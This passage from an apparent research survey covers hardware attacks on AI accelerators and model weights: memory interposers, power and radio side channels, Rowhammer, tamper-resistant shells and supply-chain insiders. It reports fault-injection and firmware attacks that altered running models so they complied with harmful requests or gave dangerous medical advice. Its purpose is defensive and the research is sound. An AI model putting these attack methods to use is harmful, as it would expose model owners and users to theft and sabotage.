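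Battering RAM exploits the lack of replay protection. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations" (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Two addresses now lead to the same memory cells, so the attacker can use one to copy or replace ciphertext stored at the other. Intel (2025) acknowledges that on SGX this let the attackers read and write protected memory at will.

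BadRAM, an attack disclosed in 2024, also made two addresses lead to the same memory cells. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that the attack cost about $10, needed access to a memory module only once and broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel and AMD responded with checks for duplicate addresses, but the delayed switch defeats them because the interposer creates no duplicates until after the check. Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven concluded that the most advanced confidential computing remains vulnerable to someone with "limited physical access to a server's motherboard".

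Battering RAM seems better suited to a dishonest supplier or repairer than TEE.fail, because it needs no bulky recording equipment. However, it works only on DDR4, while servers built for recent GPUs generally use DDR5.

### Recording traffic and radio emissions

The simplest attack on an accelerator is to record what the host sends it. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that reconstructed models by monitoring PCIe and memory traffic. Encryption now makes this much harder on Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, but most deployed models run without that mode, so the older attack is still the main concern for them.

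A chip's power use and radio emissions depend on the numbers inside it, even when the connection is encrypted. A method called *correlation power analysis* can use this dependence to recover the weights. Suppose the attacker knows that an input is 5 and suspects that the secret weight is 2 or 3. The product is then either 10 (1010 in binary) or 15 (1111). If the chip emits a stronger signal when it stores more ones, a strong signal favours 3. A single reading is too noisy to trust, so the attacker makes many recordings, called *traces*, with different inputs and keeps the guess that best predicts all of them.

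*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to use this method on Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the AI arithmetic in a modern Nvidia GPU. The researchers held a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras, while it ran a two-layer network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer and needed at most a few hundred thousand traces for a typical weight, compared with millions in earlier work. Combining several signals from the same run reduced this to about 10,000 for one weight.

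The researchers also placed an antenna a metre from a GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, with glass in between, while the card ran a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed that they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth in each of three matrices. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. Information about the weights therefore reaches the far side of the glass, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical. They add that metal shielding would solve the long-distance problem, which supports the shielded racks in the draft SL5 standard.

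A thief who wanted a complete model would face much greater difficulties. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who receives the leaked signal perfectly, with no noise. They then counted how many traces the attacker would need to make a copy that worked about as well as the original. For comparison, they gave the number needed to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher:

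| Target | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | Not applicable | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image-recognition network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights had little effect. One reason is that a network gradually discards information. By the later layers, many different pictures produce similar numbers, but the attacker needs varied numbers to tell one guess from another. Cryptographers instead design ciphers to scramble the data more at every step.

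Rounding also makes weights harder to recover. In the common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Two weights that differ by a factor of three may therefore produce the same signal, and even repeated measurements at that moment cannot tell them apart.

With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million traces. The Jetson results are compatible with this, because Horvath and colleagues attacked weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers and could choose the network's inputs. An attacker can't choose inputs that way for a language model, which first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

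Side channels are therefore a poor way for a technician to steal a frontier model today. The technician would have to get a probe close to a chip that normally sits beneath a cooler, leave it there for a very large number of runs, and then solve a problem that specialists still describe as open. A customized version of a public model is an easier target, because developers often customize by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief who already has the public model needs only those. Users' text may also be at risk. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns extracting prompts and answers, not weights, from models on small devices.

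### Corrupting the model in memory

A saboteur may only want to damage the weights, which doesn't require learning them. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt small language models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin and Jetson Thor boards, and the damaged models often complied with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Thor contains a Blackwell GPU, so this is one of the few published physical attacks on that generation, though Thor is a board for robots, not a data-centre accelerator. Both boards encrypt their memory but don't check its integrity, so they decrypt damaged data to random numbers and keep running. The researchers recommend regularly checking the weights in memory against a trusted fingerprint. Nvidia acknowledged their report in October 2026.

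Some attacks on GPU memory need no physical access. The memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and reading one row very rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. This attack, called *Rowhammer*, only requires running a program on the GPU, which a customer sharing the machine may be allowed to do.

*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such flips on an Nvidia GPU, only eight in four sections of an A6000 workstation card's memory. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra check bits with each small block of data. On these cards, error correction can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but it can fail when three are wrong.

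*GPUBreach* (2026) later used these flips to gain access to all of a GPU's memory. It captured another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card, enough that some blocks contained two or three. On an A6000 with error correction switched on, an ordinary program gained full control of the host computer. The preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes.

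Part of the problem was that the GPU let programs continue for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting an error it could not repair, which was long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted data. Even without taking control, an attacker could crash the card about once an hour.

These cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas accelerators in large AI clusters use stacked HBM. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the one HBM card they tested, an A30, or on several newer workstation and gaming cards. *GPUHammer* found none on an A100, which also has HBM. These results are encouraging, but a different pattern of reads might still flip bits in stacked memory.

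Some evidence also suggests that HBM has a related weakness. *ColumnDisturb* (Yuksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) produced disturbance errors in all four HBM2 chips it tested on a laboratory bench. The chips went one to four seconds without the refresh that normally restores their charge, and had 1.6 to 2.4 times as many errors as chips left idle. GDDR6 memory refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, so the test was much harsher than normal use.

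The A30 and A100 lack the newer kinds of HBM found in Blackwell and Rubin accelerators. This newer memory corrects some errors internally, but Lin and colleagues point out that researchers have already defeated a similar feature in DDR5. The results from older memory therefore don't show how Blackwell or Rubin would fare.

### Attacks the makers never promised to stop

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products were not meant to resist it. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research doesn't change the company's position on such physical attacks, and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because the attack is out of scope. According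 to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to withstand someone who monitors or alters the traffic between host and GPU, but not sophisticated physical attacks.

Nvidia does give advice on Rowhammer, which an attacker can carry out remotely. It issued a new security notice in August 2026, four months after Lin and colleagues told it about GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, GPUThor has no official vulnerability number, and Rowhammer affects memory chips in general, not only Nvidia's. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

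Intel and AMD can fairly say that their products weren't designed to stop physical attacks, which their documents excluded years before TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* also notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install the interposer on the machine.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use the technology because they don't trust whoever operates the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone, anywhere, contribute a server, as long as it produces a valid attestation report. Supporters of these networks argued that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment, but TEE.fail disproved this. Excluding an attack from the threat model clarifies for customers who is responsible for preventing it, but doesn't make it harder to carry out.

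For AI companies, the strength of this reply depends on where the machines are. A developer that runs models in its own guarded building mainly has to worry about its own technicians. One that rents servers also depends on the staff of the company that owns them. A developer that installs a secret model on a customer's premises, a use that Nvidia promotes, has the most reason to worry, because the customer then has the server, the administrator's password, and as much time as it likes.

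Chuang and colleagues expect attacks through memory interposers to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel has said it can't fix the encryption on existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. For now the defences are administrative, such as lists of approved processors and proof that a machine is in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes another, in which an organisation adds its own endorsement of the machines.

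De Meulemeester and Wilke list two lasting remedies. One is stronger encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is building memory into the processor's package, which leaves no slot for an interposer but limits how much memory the chip can have. HBM is already built this way, which helps explain why nobody in these experiments read a GPU's memory through a cheap interposer. But servers still need large amounts of ordinary memory, and in Nvidia's present design the host decrypts the weights and helps prove that the GPU is protected.

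Supporters of the third view propose that the accelerator obtain the weights' key directly from the owner, which would remove that dependence. The owner would never ask for a report about the host, so forging one would be useless.

Nvidia's newest racks replace the Intel or AMD host with its own Vera processor, which TEE.fail did not test. The links in these racks are encrypted, but Vera's memory could still have the weakness that TEE.fail found in Intel and AMD hosts. A buyer would need to know whether the ciphertext changes each time Vera writes the same value to memory, and whether Vera detects when someone replaces current data with an older copy.

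## Whether an accelerator can be sealed against tampering

TEE.fail and the related attacks worked because nothing stopped the researchers from reaching the wires between a processor and its memory. Sealing an accelerator would mean putting the chip, its memory and those wires inside a shell that destroys the secrets when somebody breaks in. The proposed secure weight module and a flexHEG meant to bind an openly hostile owner both depend on such a shell. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes close to requiring one. It calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator in a Weight Enclave holds confidential data unencrypted, which includes the compute cores as well as the circuits that store keys.

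Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs) have built tamper-resistant shells for decades, but an accelerator is harder to seal because it gives off far more heat, has more cables and belongs to a cluster in which something breaks every day.

### How a shell detects a break-in and responds

The walls of a *tamper-responsive* enclosure contain a thin conductor that runs back and forth, forming a mesh too fine to drill through without damaging it. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds) and treats a sudden change as an attack.

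Some attacks leave the mesh intact, so the shell needs other sensors. A light sensor can detect when someone opens a dark enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. An attacker might freeze the memory chips before cutting the power, because very cold chips keep their contents longer without it. Another method is to send radio waves around the inside of the shell and detect changes in how they reflect, though tests of one prototype used only metal probes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that several sensors should each be able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one.

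A battery powers the sensors and a small memory that holds the most important key, so both keep working when the machine is unplugged. When a sensor trips, the circuit erases that key, a step called *zeroisation*, and everything encrypted with the key becomes unreadable.

Zeroisation works well for an HSM, whose secrets are a few short keys. An accelerator also holds readable weights in its HBM. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so overwriting all of it would take at least

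80 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.027 seconds

and the chip would have to keep working while somebody broke into it. Petrie and Aarne expect active sensors to respond in closer to a millisecond. Cutting the power clears HBM too, but not instantly. If the chip encrypted its HBM, erasing one key would be enough, which is a good reason for buyers to ask Nvidia whether its newer chips do this.

Erasing keys protects the owner's secrets, but an owner who wants to escape a rule could still use the chip afterwards, so a flexHEG might also have to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and colleagues suggest blowing many microscopic fuses on the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant with *antifuses*, which start disconnected and join permanently under a high voltage. The chip would work only with the right pattern of connections, and the alarm would scramble it. Designers have to build antifuses into the chip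 from the start. Capacitors, which could release a destructive surge into critical parts, would be easier to add to an existing board. A more experimental option is a film of *nanothermite*, a reactive material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

The shell could also work without a battery if the device derived its key from the shell's walls. Small manufacturing variations give each mesh slightly different electrical properties, and the device can compute a key from them whenever it starts. This is called a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF. Drilling through the wall changes these properties, so the device can no longer compute the key. But computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and an attacker might probe the wires that carry it. A PUF is also a weak way to disable chips permanently. If the chip needs the key only to decrypt its firmware,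 an attacker who obtains one decrypted copy can use it on every chip.

### When evidence after the fact is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler, because it only has to show an inspector that someone opened it. Numbered seals and cameras are familiar ways to do this, and the enclosure probably needs no battery.

Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on what the inspector can still do after finding a broken seal. An accelerator being delivered contains no weights, so if its seal is broken on arrival, the company can refuse to install it. Evidence can also be enough against sabotage if somebody finds it before the company relies on the damaged results. It is not enough to protect weights in a running machine, because the company can't get a stolen copy back.

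The number of machines an attacker has to open matters as well. Suppose an inspector checks *n* machines at random and always recognises a broken seal. If somebody has opened a fraction *f* of the machines, the chance of catching them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Tamper-evident seals are better suited to agreements between states than to protecting a model's weights. A state trying to evade a treaty might open 1,000 machines out of 100,000, and an inspector who checked 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. A spy trying to steal weights might open only one machine, which the same inspection would find about 0.3% of the time.

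Petrie and Aarne note that people reportedly defeated some seals used during the Cold War, though they think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. They also warn that someone could disguise tampering as maintenance.

### The record of small sealed devices

The main American standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys is FIPS 140-3. It has four levels, and its physical requirements become stricter at each one. This summary combines a table by the testing company atsec (2019) with the details in AMD's *Physical Security*:

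| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, numbered seals, barriers to probing through openings, and immediate erasure when someone opens a cover or door; sensors for abnormal conditions, or tests showing that such conditions don't weaken the device |
| 4 | Detection and erasure across the whole enclosure, active protection against abnormal conditions, and defences against deliberately caused faults |

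Drilling through the wall of a level 3 device, instead of opening its door, may not set off the alarm. The draft SL5 standard requires at least level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but it sets no level for accelerators and lets each company choose the mechanism based on its assessment of the threat.

Few devices reach level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. In November 1998 IBM's 4758, a card that plugs into a server, became the first to qualify, under an earlier version of the standard. IBM also sold a version with weaker tamper detection, which earned only level 3. According to Tech Monitor, IBM said the 4758 would erase itself if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or extreme heat or cold. NIST's *Certificate #4079* lists a later card, the 4769, at level 4. NIST marks that certificate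 as historical because the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, was retired, not because of a discovered weakness. Gervis (2025) explained in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* that vendors can no longer use those certificates to support new federal purchases.

Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the level 4 devices then on sale. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because makers publish little about their defences and a state that had defeated them would keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

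In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758 running the company's banking software. They needed about 20 minutes' access to the card, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The software let that employee create thousands of related short keys, and cracking any one of them was enough to make the card export its stronger keys. The shell raised no alarm because nobody had touched it. IBM corrected the software. A sealed accelerator could fail in the same way if its interface let an attacker combine permitted commands to extract secrets.

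Payment terminals have a worse record. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, attacked two certified models that were common in British shops. Each had tamper sensors around its keys, but the wire between the customer's card and the terminal's processor lay outside the protected area and carried unencrypted data. On one model they could tap this wire with a bent paper clip through an opening in the case and record card details and PINs. To avoid the same mistake in accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues insist on protecting every place where data is unencrypted.

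A determined attacker can also probe the inside of the chip itself. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer, described reading secrets from a security chip used in personal computers by placing a probe on one of its internal connections. The work took about six months. The chip had no battery, so it couldn't respond to tampering while it was switched off.

The tools for examining and altering a chip's circuits are getting cheaper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions electron microscopes, which can image the circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. The smaller features and additional wiring layers of modern chips partly offset this by making a particular circuit harder to find and reach.

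### Heat, cables and the size of the shell

Most research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which has to get out through the shell. One option is to put the mesh between the chip and its cooling plate. The temperature difference across such a layer is

Δ*T* = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

Suppose the chip has an area of 16 square centimetres and the mesh layer between it and the cooling plate is a tenth of a millimetre thick. Many small devices use a mesh on plastic film, which conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. With that material, the chip would have to be 375 °C hotter than the plate, so it would fail. With silicon, which conducts roughly 150 watts per metre per degree, the difference would be only half a degree. A mesh under the cooling plate is therefore possible in principle,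 but probably not with the materials that HSM makers commonly use.

The other option is to enclose the cooling plate as well. An air-cooled unit then needs holes, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. The closed loop leaves fewer openings, but somebody would have to break the seal to fix a leak.

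An attacker can also exploit the cables that pass through the shell. Any data leaving the shell has to be encrypted, and the power line can leak information through a side channel. If every GPU has its own shell, even the links between neighbouring GPUs need encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. Nvidia now has dedicated circuits for this, so the overhead should be lower on recent chips.

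A shell around a whole rack avoids much of this work, because the links between GPUs stay inside and the shell can follow standard rack dimensions. But it has to enclose many more parts that can fail. If each GPU has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one of 72 will fail is

1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that sealed enclosures stay closed, so they suggest including spare accelerators. If six of a rack's 72 accelerators were spares and failures were independent, only about 2% of racks would run out of spares within four years. The company would pay for about 9% more accelerators than it used, and the software would have to work around the failed ones. Working around them is easier in Nvidia's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where a failed chip interrupts the routes between others.

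A single breach of a rack-sized shell also exposes more. A very large model may be split across all 72 GPUs in the rack, so someone who opens a chip-sized shell gets only a fraction of the weights, unless the chip also holds a key to the rest. Someone who gets into the rack undetected could reach the whole model. A small shell inside a larger one would be safer than either alone, since the outer shell would make it harder to bring tools near the chip.

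### False alarms and repairs in a large cluster

A sealed device can't always distinguish an attack from an accident. According to IBM's manual for the 4769 card, either can trip a sensor, after which the card erases its device key and never works again. Removing the battery power has the same result. A bank with a few spare cards can tolerate this, but it would be harder for an AI company.

Suppose the company has 100,000 sealed units with one accelerator each, and that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year. That makes

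100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 false alarms a year

or about two a week. If each alarm only erased keys, the company could restart the interrupted work and prepare the unit for use again. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, the company would lose 0.1% of its accelerators a year, worth about $14 million at $10 million for a rack of 72. Neither is a large cost for a company of that size.

Simultaneous alarms would be much worse. A cooling failure could overheat thousands of units at once, and if the temperature sensors responded by blowing fuses, the failure could destroy a cluster. A technician who wanted to delay a rival's training run could try to cause this deliberately, and would only need to trigger the sensors, not defeat the shell.

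After a year of two false alarms a week, guards might also be slow to respond to a real one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the owner can investigate any unit that stops sending it. The investigators would still need a way to tell whether a sensor had failed or someone had tried to tamper with the unit.

Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. The 4769, for instance, has no X-ray sensor, according to IBM (2021). This allows the sort of X-ray inspection for hidden tampering that the SL5 draft recommends, but also lets an attacker study the inside of the card without setting off the alarm.

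Repairs are more frequent than false alarms in this example. If 1% of the units need one each year, that is

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 repairs a year

or about three supervised openings a day. The company can erase the keys before each opening, so the technician has no weights to steal. But a technician who planted a recorder during the repair would then have it sealed inside, where the shell would make it harder to find.

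The company could instead throw away every unit that fails. It would lose about 1% of its accelerators a year, or 4% over four years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in total cost in ordinary circumstances, and about 5% if regulations required it. Discarding failed units may therefore be affordable, but probably only for a company that has a strong reason to seal its chips.

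Batteries also need replacing. IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries* tells customers to have two coin cells and a USB power supply ready before they start. If the batteries in 100,000 units lasted five years, technicians would have to change them in about 55 units a day. If the batteries were outside the shell, technicians could change them without opening it, but each visit would bring someone within reach of a running accelerator.

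### How long it might take

*AI Security Priorities* reports that leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to 4 years. If work began when the agenda came out in July 2026, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030, while the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029. The agenda cites Sommerhalder's chapter *Hardware Security Module* (2023) for the estimate, but the chapter gives no such timeline and names no firm that made one.

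The agenda is more convincing when it says that FIPS 140-3 was not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope. A manufacturer that only put an accelerator in a level 4 enclosure would meet a demanding standard, but one designed for a different threat. The agenda therefore calls for a stricter specification with active detection, zeroisation, hardened enclosures, and defences against attacks that use power measurements or electromagnetic signals.

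Petrie and Aarne proposed starting with an easier project, which would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres within one to three years, using 2 to 10 person-years of work. It is part of a flexHEG programme that they estimated would cost $10 million to $100 million. They would make protection against openly hostile states a separate project, and they think governments may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible, since some have classified knowledge of hardware security. Their report, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use but doesn't test a shell.

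As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a tamper-responsive shell around a working data-centre accelerator. A company that needs protection sooner can use the building as the shell, as RAND proposes for inference-only data centres.

### What a fair test would involve

No commercial testing service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker, according to *AI Security Priorities*. The agenda proposes compensating by giving testers advantages that a state would have to work for, including insider credentials, access to the building and full knowledge of the design.

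For a sealed accelerator, the testers should also get many identical units to destroy, because a state can buy or steal spares, practise on 50 of them and use only the method that works on its real target. The units should be running at full power in a real rack, because a shell that holds on a laboratory bench may have weak points around its pipes and cables. The testers should also be able to pose as repair staff, since repair staff must be able to open the shell unless the company discards every failed unit.

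Testers should try to copy planted weights, alter a unit without leaving evidence, and set off thousands of alarms at once. The third goal is easy to overlook, but a shell that withstood only the first two attacks would make sabotage easier.

Even if the testers failed on all 20 units they attacked, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those odds might deter a technician with one chance at a rack, especially as a failure would set off the alarm, but they might not deter a state with several recruits in different buildings. The testers should therefore report how far the most promising attack got and how much it cost, so that a company can compare the cost with the $1 billion that an OC5 attacker might spend.

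## Whether the makers and key holders can be trusted

A sealed shell protects an accelerator only after someone closes it. The people who designed and built the chip could have tampered with it before then, and whoever signs its firmware may be able to get past the shell later. They are physical insiders too, though most of them never enter a data centre. The building-first view has the same problem, because guards have to let in the machines that suppliers deliver. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms".

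### From the design files to the scrapyard

At each stage of an accelerator's life, a dishonest worker has different opportunities and leaves different traces:

| Stage | What one dishonest worker could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Add a hidden circuit or weaken the circuit that generates keys | Review by colleagues, or mathematical checks of the design |
| Foundry (the factory that makes the chips) | Alter the patterns it prints onto the silicon | Comparing a finished chip with the design under an electron microscope |
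| Packaging | Add a small extra chip beside the real one | X-rays and electrical tests |
| Burning in identity keys | Copy keys, or certify a key that belongs to no real chip | One identity in two places, or more certificates than chips |
| Firmware signing | Sign firmware that leaks weights | A signed version missing from the published list |
| Server assembly | Load altered firmware or fit an extra part | Firmware fingerprints, or comparison with a reference board |
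| Shipping | Open the crate and do the same | Broken seals or unexplained delays |
| Repair | Fit a tampered spare, or keep a "faulty" drive | Serial numbers, a trained escort, a new attestation check |
| Disposal | Recover keys and data, or sell old parts as new | Counting the parts that reach the shredder |

From server assembly onwards, a worker can usually tamper only with machines within reach. Someone who alters the design can affect every chip made from it, and someone who signs bad firmware can also affect chips that customers installed years ago. But the early stages are harder for one person to tamper with, because colleagues review a design and a foundry worker would have to find the right place among billions of transistors. Two dishonest people at different companies could do more, because one could hide what the other had changed. NIST published a white paper on this kind of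 collusion in October 2025.

Attackers can tamper with hardware while it is being shipped. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants and sending it on.

Identity keys need special care because attestation depends on them. If the factory's equipment generates a key and writes it into the chip, a copy exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and a worker could save it. Having the chip generate its own key and reveal only the public half avoids this risk. But a worker could still add an extra public key to the batch that the maker certifies and keep the matching private key on a laptop.

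Either trick would let a thief impersonate a genuine accelerator, much as the Intel key stolen in TEE.fail allowed forged reports about processors. A company that releases weights only to chips on a list of those it bought would reject the extra identity but accept a key copied from a listed chip. The list therefore offers less protection against a factory thief than against someone who extracts a key from a second-hand server.

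Rogue firmware is easier to notice, because its unfamiliar fingerprint would appear in the attestation report. A key service that accepts only versions its owner has approved would refuse to release the weights. If the service accepts any version the maker publishes, the dishonest signer only has to get the bad version onto the maker's list.

### A model altered from the network card

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that started from one of two supporting components: the data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, or the baseboard management controller, which technicians use remotely. The attack didn't require changing the accelerator. According to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the firm worked with Nvidia on the demonstration.

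According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting, the attacker must already control one of these components, and certain protective settings must be off. The attacker can then use the data processing unit to read and change code and data in the server's memory.

The researchers used this access to alter a model's weights while it was running. In one test, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute and users saw no sign of it, according to a Taiwanese report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

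A check of the model's files would not have caught this. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation that a privileged component can change the model in memory after the normal checks have finished. Subtler changes might do more damage than a wrong answer about Taiwan. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's example of a coding model that develops a slight preference for "an unsafe dependency", meaning outside software with a security hole.

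Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these results because it sells monitoring for AI data centres. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a service that compares a machine's firmware with 15 million known-good versions. The company also joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups in December 2025, according to an Eclypsium press release (2025). However, two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible.

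According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how customers configure them. Both can be right, because protections such as confidential computing are meant to keep components like these out of protected memory, but most deployed models run without confidential computing.

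The demonstration therefore gives good evidence of what an attacker can do after taking over a supporting component, but little evidence of how hard the takeover is. An insider could make the takeover easier. A repairer might install an already compromised data processing unit, or an assembler might switch off a protective setting that nobody checks again.

### Firmware flaws and counterfeit parts

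Some attackers won't need an insider because the firmware already has flaws. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia security researchers report 18 vulnerabilities in management-controller firmware used in data centres and nine working exploits. They warn that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

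Eclypsium found in 2019 that malicious code left by one customer in a rented server's management controller could survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and still be there when the next customer arrived. A company that rents a server, or gets one back from repair, should check or replace the controller's firmware as well as erase the drives.

Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns of server firmware bypasses and of counterfeit chips entering global distribution. A firmware bypass is a way around the checks that should keep unauthorised code off a device. A counterfeit may be an old part with a new label. Its seller usually wants money rather than model weights, but a spy could use the same gap in the supply chain. Attestation should expose a fake accelerator because it has no genuine identity key, but it doesn't cover the hundreds of simpler parts on a board,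 such as power regulators.

### Hardware Trojans: many demonstrations, no confirmed case

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. It typically stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a particular input value. It might then leak a key, switch off memory isolation or corrupt a calculation.

Researchers have shown that hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, are possible. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which examines whether attackers could hide Trojans in the standard building blocks of chip designs, cites a project that added a Trojan to a finished layout and had the chip made. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a dishonest foundry or a supplier of part of the design could sabotage a chip. The altered circuit passes the designer's final tests, but its arithmetic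 units wear out unusually fast and then start making errors, which the owner might blame on ordinary ageing.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) splits an attack between an altered model and an altered chip. It covers custom chips for small devices and explicitly excludes commercial GPUs. The evidence for Trojans in data-centre accelerators is therefore weaker than one might expect from the number of papers on Trojans.

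No hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator appears to have been publicly confirmed. The most famous allegation about servers came in 2018, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

Attacks on AI software are much better documented. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) mentions more than 100 malicious models discovered on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in early 2024. As with stolen weights, a lack of public cases doesn't prove that nobody has planted a hardware Trojan, especially as few customers have the equipment to find one. But a state can often get what it wants through a firmware flaw, which is cheaper to exploit and easier to explain as an accident.

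### What tests and inspections can find

The SL5 draft requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They should catch missing or badly built features, which may be the likelier problem, but not a Trojan that behaves perfectly until its trigger arrives. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, testers who tried a billion numbers a second would need

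2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 18 billion seconds

or about 585 years to try them all.

The draft also requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These can reveal an extra chip in a package but will probably miss a few altered transistors. A laboratory normally has to strip and photograph the chip layer by layer to find those, which destroys the chip.

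*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* cites a 2023 contest in which one team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips and another looked for them by comparing microscope images with the original designs. The second team found 37. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, a 28-nanometre design. Current accelerators have much smaller features and far more of them, so they would be harder to check.

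Even a perfect inspection has to include the right chip. Suppose a company buys 100,000 accelerators and inspects a share *s* of them at random. If *b* of them are bad, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

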